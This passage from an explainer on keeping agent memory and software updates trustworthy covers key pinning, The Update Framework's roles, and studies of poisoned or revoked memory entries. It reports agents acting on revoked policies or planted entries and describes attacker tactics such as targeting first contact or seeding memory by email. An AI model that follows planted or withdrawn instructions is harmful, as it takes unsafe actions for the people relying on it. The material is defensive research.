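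The three-day wait looks perfect only because the model has the courier repair every bad copy within three days.

Withdrawing the bad copy after three days cuts the expected exposure to 0.003 × 3 = 0.009 days, or about 13 minutes. A firm that takes the latest copy still averages 1.1 bad days, so pinning is now better even when harm builds up slowly. But withdrawal doesn't undo harm done at first contact, and the notice has to reach everyone. If one firm in ten never hears that the copy was bad, the average rises to 0.12 days, nearly all of it at the firms that didn't hear.

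### When the attacker picks the day

All these figures assume that the firm pins at a random moment. If an attacker can instead corrupt the courier's server for any three days they choose, the firm that takes the latest copy is certain to get three bad days. The firm that pins gets a year of bad days if it pins during those three days, and none otherwise.

An attacker can often guess the day of first contact, because many customers install a tool in the week it launches and Wikipedia's snapshots follow a timetable. An attacker can also send the bad copy only to clients that have never connected before, so every new client pins it while existing users see nothing wrong. With agent memory, the attacker can initiate the first contact by sending an email.

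A firm can reduce the risk of pinning a bad first copy by fetching it on several days and from different networks before pinning it, as the notaries in Perspectives did for SSH keys. It should also plan for having to withdraw a pin.

### Expiry, replacement keys and recall lists

An expiry date ends a pin even if nobody notices a problem. This limits how long a bad pin can last, but it also removes good records. In Motwani's tests of agent memory, untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. With the labels enforced and no attacker present, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick failed to find a needed detail in 2%, 1% and 4% of requests, respectively. Without the defence, they always found it.

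A backup key, like the one HPKP required, helps only if clients pinned it in advance and the thief didn't get it too.

With signed replacement, the owner uses the old key to sign a statement naming the new one, and clients that pinned the old key switch to the new key. This works for routine changes, but anyone who steals the old key can also sign a replacement.

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how two Linux distributions faced this problem in 2008. An intruder broke into the server that signed Fedora's software, and Fedora sent out its new key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one. At Red Hat, an intruder got several malicious versions of OpenSSH signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe in special hardware, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting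 the signed packages.

A recall list names the bad items, as Go's vulnerability database did with the fake BoltDB. An attacker who controls the connection can block the list or send an outdated version, as with SSH's lists of revoked certificates. A list of hashes identifies only exact copies, so it can't find a note in which an agent paraphrased the bad item.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) combines these tools in one design for software updates. It grew out of the updater for the Tor privacy network, with work beginning in 2009. A publisher using TUF divides its authority among four roles, each with its own keys. The lifetimes in the table come from TUF's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

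| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are | Usual lifetime of what it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the list of keys for every role | offline | 1 year |
| Targets | the names, sizes and hashes of approved files | offline | 1 year |
| Snapshot | the current version number of each targets list | may be online | 1 day |
| Timestamp | the hash and version of the current snapshot | online | 1 day |

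The specification published by The Update Framework sets out what a client does at each update. Suppose the courier distributes its tool definition this way:

1. The firm's program starts from the root file that came with it and asks for the next version. It accepts that version only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer version, and stops if the last one has expired.
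2. It fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. It fetches the snapshot, which must match the timestamp file. No list in it may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared.
4. It fetches the targets list, which must have the version number given in the snapshot and must not have expired.
5. It downloads the tool definition and checks its size and hash against the list.

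Steps 2 to 4 protect against old copies, while identity pins and content pins do not. Suppose version 1 of the definition has a fault that version 2 fixes, and an attacker on the network sends version 1 with its genuine signatures. A program that has already seen version 2 rejects the older version numbers. A program that hasn't seen it may accept the old files until the timestamp expires, normally within a day. After that, it stops and reports that somebody may be withholding updates.

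The same mechanism can recall a bad definition. When the courier finds one, it signs a new targets list that omits the definition, and an attacker without the courier's keys can hide that list for only about a day. TUF doesn't remove copies that clients have already installed.

Separating the roles limits what a thief can do with stolen keys. An intruder on the courier's server might get the snapshot and timestamp keys, because they are online. With those, the intruder could keep clients on an old targets list until that list or the root file expired, but could not approve a new file. A thief with only the targets keys couldn't get a malicious list accepted, because the snapshot and timestamp files would not refer to it. The root role can replace any stolen key, and because it can require several signatures, the theft of one root key need not compromise the system.

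The version check can itself prolong an attack. An intruder with the online keys could publish files numbered 1,000,000, and clients would then reject the courier's genuine version 58 as old. In TUF, when the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored copies of those files, along with the inflated version numbers.

The TUF specification assumes that the first root file is good, so TUF manages every later change but not the first contact. If attackers get enough root keys to sign a new root file, the publisher has to distribute a replacement by another route. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines by then.

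Daily signing also has a drawback, since updates stop if the publisher's signing process fails. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post by the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a fairly narrow threat.

TUF's root file also gives publishers an orderly way to move to new signature schemes, which they may need if Valsorda is right about elliptic curves. They would have to switch before attackers can work out the old private keys, because after that attackers could sign replacements too.

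### Revoked memories that agents still follow

Agent memory has its own problem with withdrawn facts, which Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) measured in September in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. Many memory systems use soft revocation. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old fact invalid but keeps it, so that people can later see what the agent believed at the time. The mark protects the agent only if something checks it when the agent reads the fact.

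The researchers tested Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They put a revoked policy and its replacement into each system and asked an ordinary question. An agent then read the retrieved facts and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy said one reviewer was enough to approve a software release, and the new policy forbade this. Nine models each made ten attempts at every scenario.

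No system enforced revocation in every case. When the researchers supplied the change as plain text and left the system to detect the contradiction, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded a revocation. Graphiti recorded it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass these records to the application, so no application could filter by them.

When the researchers wrote the revocation directly into memory, two setups returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its standard filter for expired records switched off. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tend to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The agents saw the text of both policies but not the marks showing which was revoked, and took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

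The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 81% in scenarios where nothing else in the prompt opposed the action, and 12.9% where the prompt forbade it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the prohibition may not explain the whole gap.

Signatures and source labels would not have helped, because the revoked policy did come from the organisation. A filter that removed marked records before the agent read them cut unsafe actions to 0 of 1,620. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the model had no information about which facts were outdated.

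The filter stopped working once an agent had written its own decision into memory. In runs on Graphiti where the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the researchers saved that decision as an ordinary record and gave a related task to a new agent. The filter still removed the revoked policy, but the saved decision had no mark. The new agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and the rate reached 83.1% two tasks later. When Graphiti's own intake process decided what to save, it kept only 12% of these decisions, and the corresponding rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

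Review by a second agent was little use when both agents read from the same memory. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewer that ran its own query on the shared memory chose it too in 341 of 354 runs. Filtering every agent's reads reduced this to zero.

### A guard at the point of reading

Shen and colleagues then built a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system and works in two stages:

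1. It withholds every record that the system has marked revoked.
2. It looks for pairs of the remaining records that are about the same subject but conflict, for example by giving different amounts. If the timestamps show which is older, it withholds that one. If they don't, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

An earlier version treated the higher-ranked record as the newer one. On a store that exposed no marks or dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

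When the system exposed its revocation marks, the guard and the filter both had zero unsafe actions, as expected, since both read the same field. The plain-text changes were a more informative test because the system had often recorded no revocation for them. The table shows unsafe actions in 810 trials.

| Memory system | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| mem0, in two configurations | 5 and 24, with a filter on marked records | 0 and 0 |
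| Zep | 364 | 315 |
| Graphiti | 81 | 83 |
| cognee | 44 | 53 |

The guard helped on mem0, helped a little on Zep, and did slightly worse than no guard on the other two, because it also reacted to conflicts unrelated to the revocation. Across all configurations in the plain-text test, it withheld 22 of the 132 current records it checked. Firms should therefore mark revocations explicitly where they can and use the conflict check as a fallback.

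### Tracing what the agent derived

Withdrawing a bad entry does not remove what the agent derived from it. Suppose an intruder altered the courier's rates page on Monday, and the agent used it until Thursday. *MemTX* (2026), a design that handles memory updates as transactions, follows the recorded links from the bad entry to everything derived from it, directly or indirectly, and repairs each kind of record differently. At the firm, this might produce the following list.

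| What the agent derived from the bad page | Repair |
|---|---|
| A note that parcels above 20 kilograms are cheaper by road | revoke it |
| A weekly summary that includes the note | take it out of use and rebuild it from the remaining sources |
| A booking that the firm can still cancel | cancel it |
| A payment that has gone through | log it as a loss that the program can't reverse |

The method can repair a derived item only if its link to the source was recorded. Motwani tested this by retracting every document that had carried a planted item. Without source labels, 67–93% of the planted items that the agents had saved stayed in memory, compared with none when labels were used. Because Motwani assigned labels by session, a retraction would also remove good notes from the same session, and the test didn't count those.

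Ordinary memory systems don't follow such links. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or replaced source records in six such systems and found that 69.8–94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their method takes every descendant out of service, then restores only those it can rebuild and check. By design, this leaves no affected item in use, provided the links are complete.

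This protects the agent from the bad source, but the agent loses much of what it had learned. On a benchmark of tool use, the method restored 22–45% of the descendants it could try to rebuild, and on a benchmark of long-running memory it restored as little as 5% after a deletion. Trying to rebuild everything restored only slightly more.

### Which descendants need repair

Taking every descendant of a bad copy out of service is cautious, because many of them are still correct. Suppose an agent sends a parcel by road if it is heavy or the customer isn't in a hurry, and its memory says both are true. If the manager later corrects the weight from heavy to light, the decision still stands because the customer isn't in a hurry.

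Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in a simulated supply-chain assistant in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* Only about a quarter of the memories derived from a corrected fact were wrong, but leaving a wrong one in place lowered accuracy on related questions from 99.6% to 90.7%.

In one experiment, a model was asked to record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. In chains of five steps, these links reached about half of all descendants but 95–100% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The selective links worked because they nearly always included enough sources to settle the conclusion on their own. In the parcel example, recording "the customer isn't in a hurry" is enough. If that fact later changes, the program works out the decision again from all the inputs, including the weight.

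This saved 44–57% of the recalculation in the simulation. On public tasks in which each answer depended on every earlier step, nearly every descendant of a corrected fact was wrong, so there was little recalculation to save. The study covered only honest mistakes and didn't test what happens when an attacker causes a link to go missing. MemLineage has the same weakness.

### Rolling back and replaying

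*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a program that repairs an agent's work as well as its memory. Given a failed task and the faulty memory entries behind it, the program deletes those entries, traces the steps that relied on them, keeps any step that an unaffected source also supports, and reruns the steps that the final answer needs.

| Method | Failed answers corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Model calls per case |
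|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace links and rerun the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace links and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

The test had 150 constructed cases, and each method ran once. The third column shows whether the same request failed again when a fresh agent used the repaired memory. Rerunning only the affected steps corrected the most answers at low cost, but more than a quarter of those answers went wrong again, including 78.1% of those involving out-of-date entries.

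The program's rule for keeping items may contribute to this. The program keeps a derived memory if at least one of its sources is unaffected, and it kept 141 of the 143 it examined. Chae and colleagues point out that this rule fails when a conclusion needs several facts. If the agent should use road transport only for parcels that are heavy and not urgent, a correct record that a parcel is not urgent doesn't justify using road transport once the parcel's recorded weight turns out to be wrong.

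### Removing the bad without the good

Deleting a bad entry works well if somebody knows which one it is and the agent hasn't built on it. In *MemPoison*'s tests, deleting the planted entry and searching the memory again corrected more than 90% of the poisoned answers.

An agent that has to find the entry itself may delete too much. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, poisoned agents in 24 combinations of software, memory system and model, then gave each the same general request to clean up its memory. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they removed it and kept all the required good memories in only 56.1%. The combinations ranged from 21% to 93%, and no memory system was consistently the best.

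Source records help here as well. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, compares seven recovery procedures. Deleting entries from untrusted sources had the highest recovery score, 0.64. In a separate run, detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. No automatic procedure could save an entry that mixed a planted instruction with a true fact from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction also deleted the fact. The format's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

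Repair must also cover the current session. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) notes that by the time a detector flags a document, the agent may already have used it in its summaries, plans and cached text, and deleting the stored record changes none of these. Every ordinary forgetting method the study tested failed at least one of its checks. Rerunning only the affected parts of the session matched a full restart with a fraction of the work.

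Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that a restored agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, which an outside service then treats as new. The firm could pay the courier twice, or the agent could regain a permission that the manager had withdrawn. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback. Before restoring Monday's memory, the firm needs a separate record of every payment, message and permission change since Monday, and the agent must check it before acting again.
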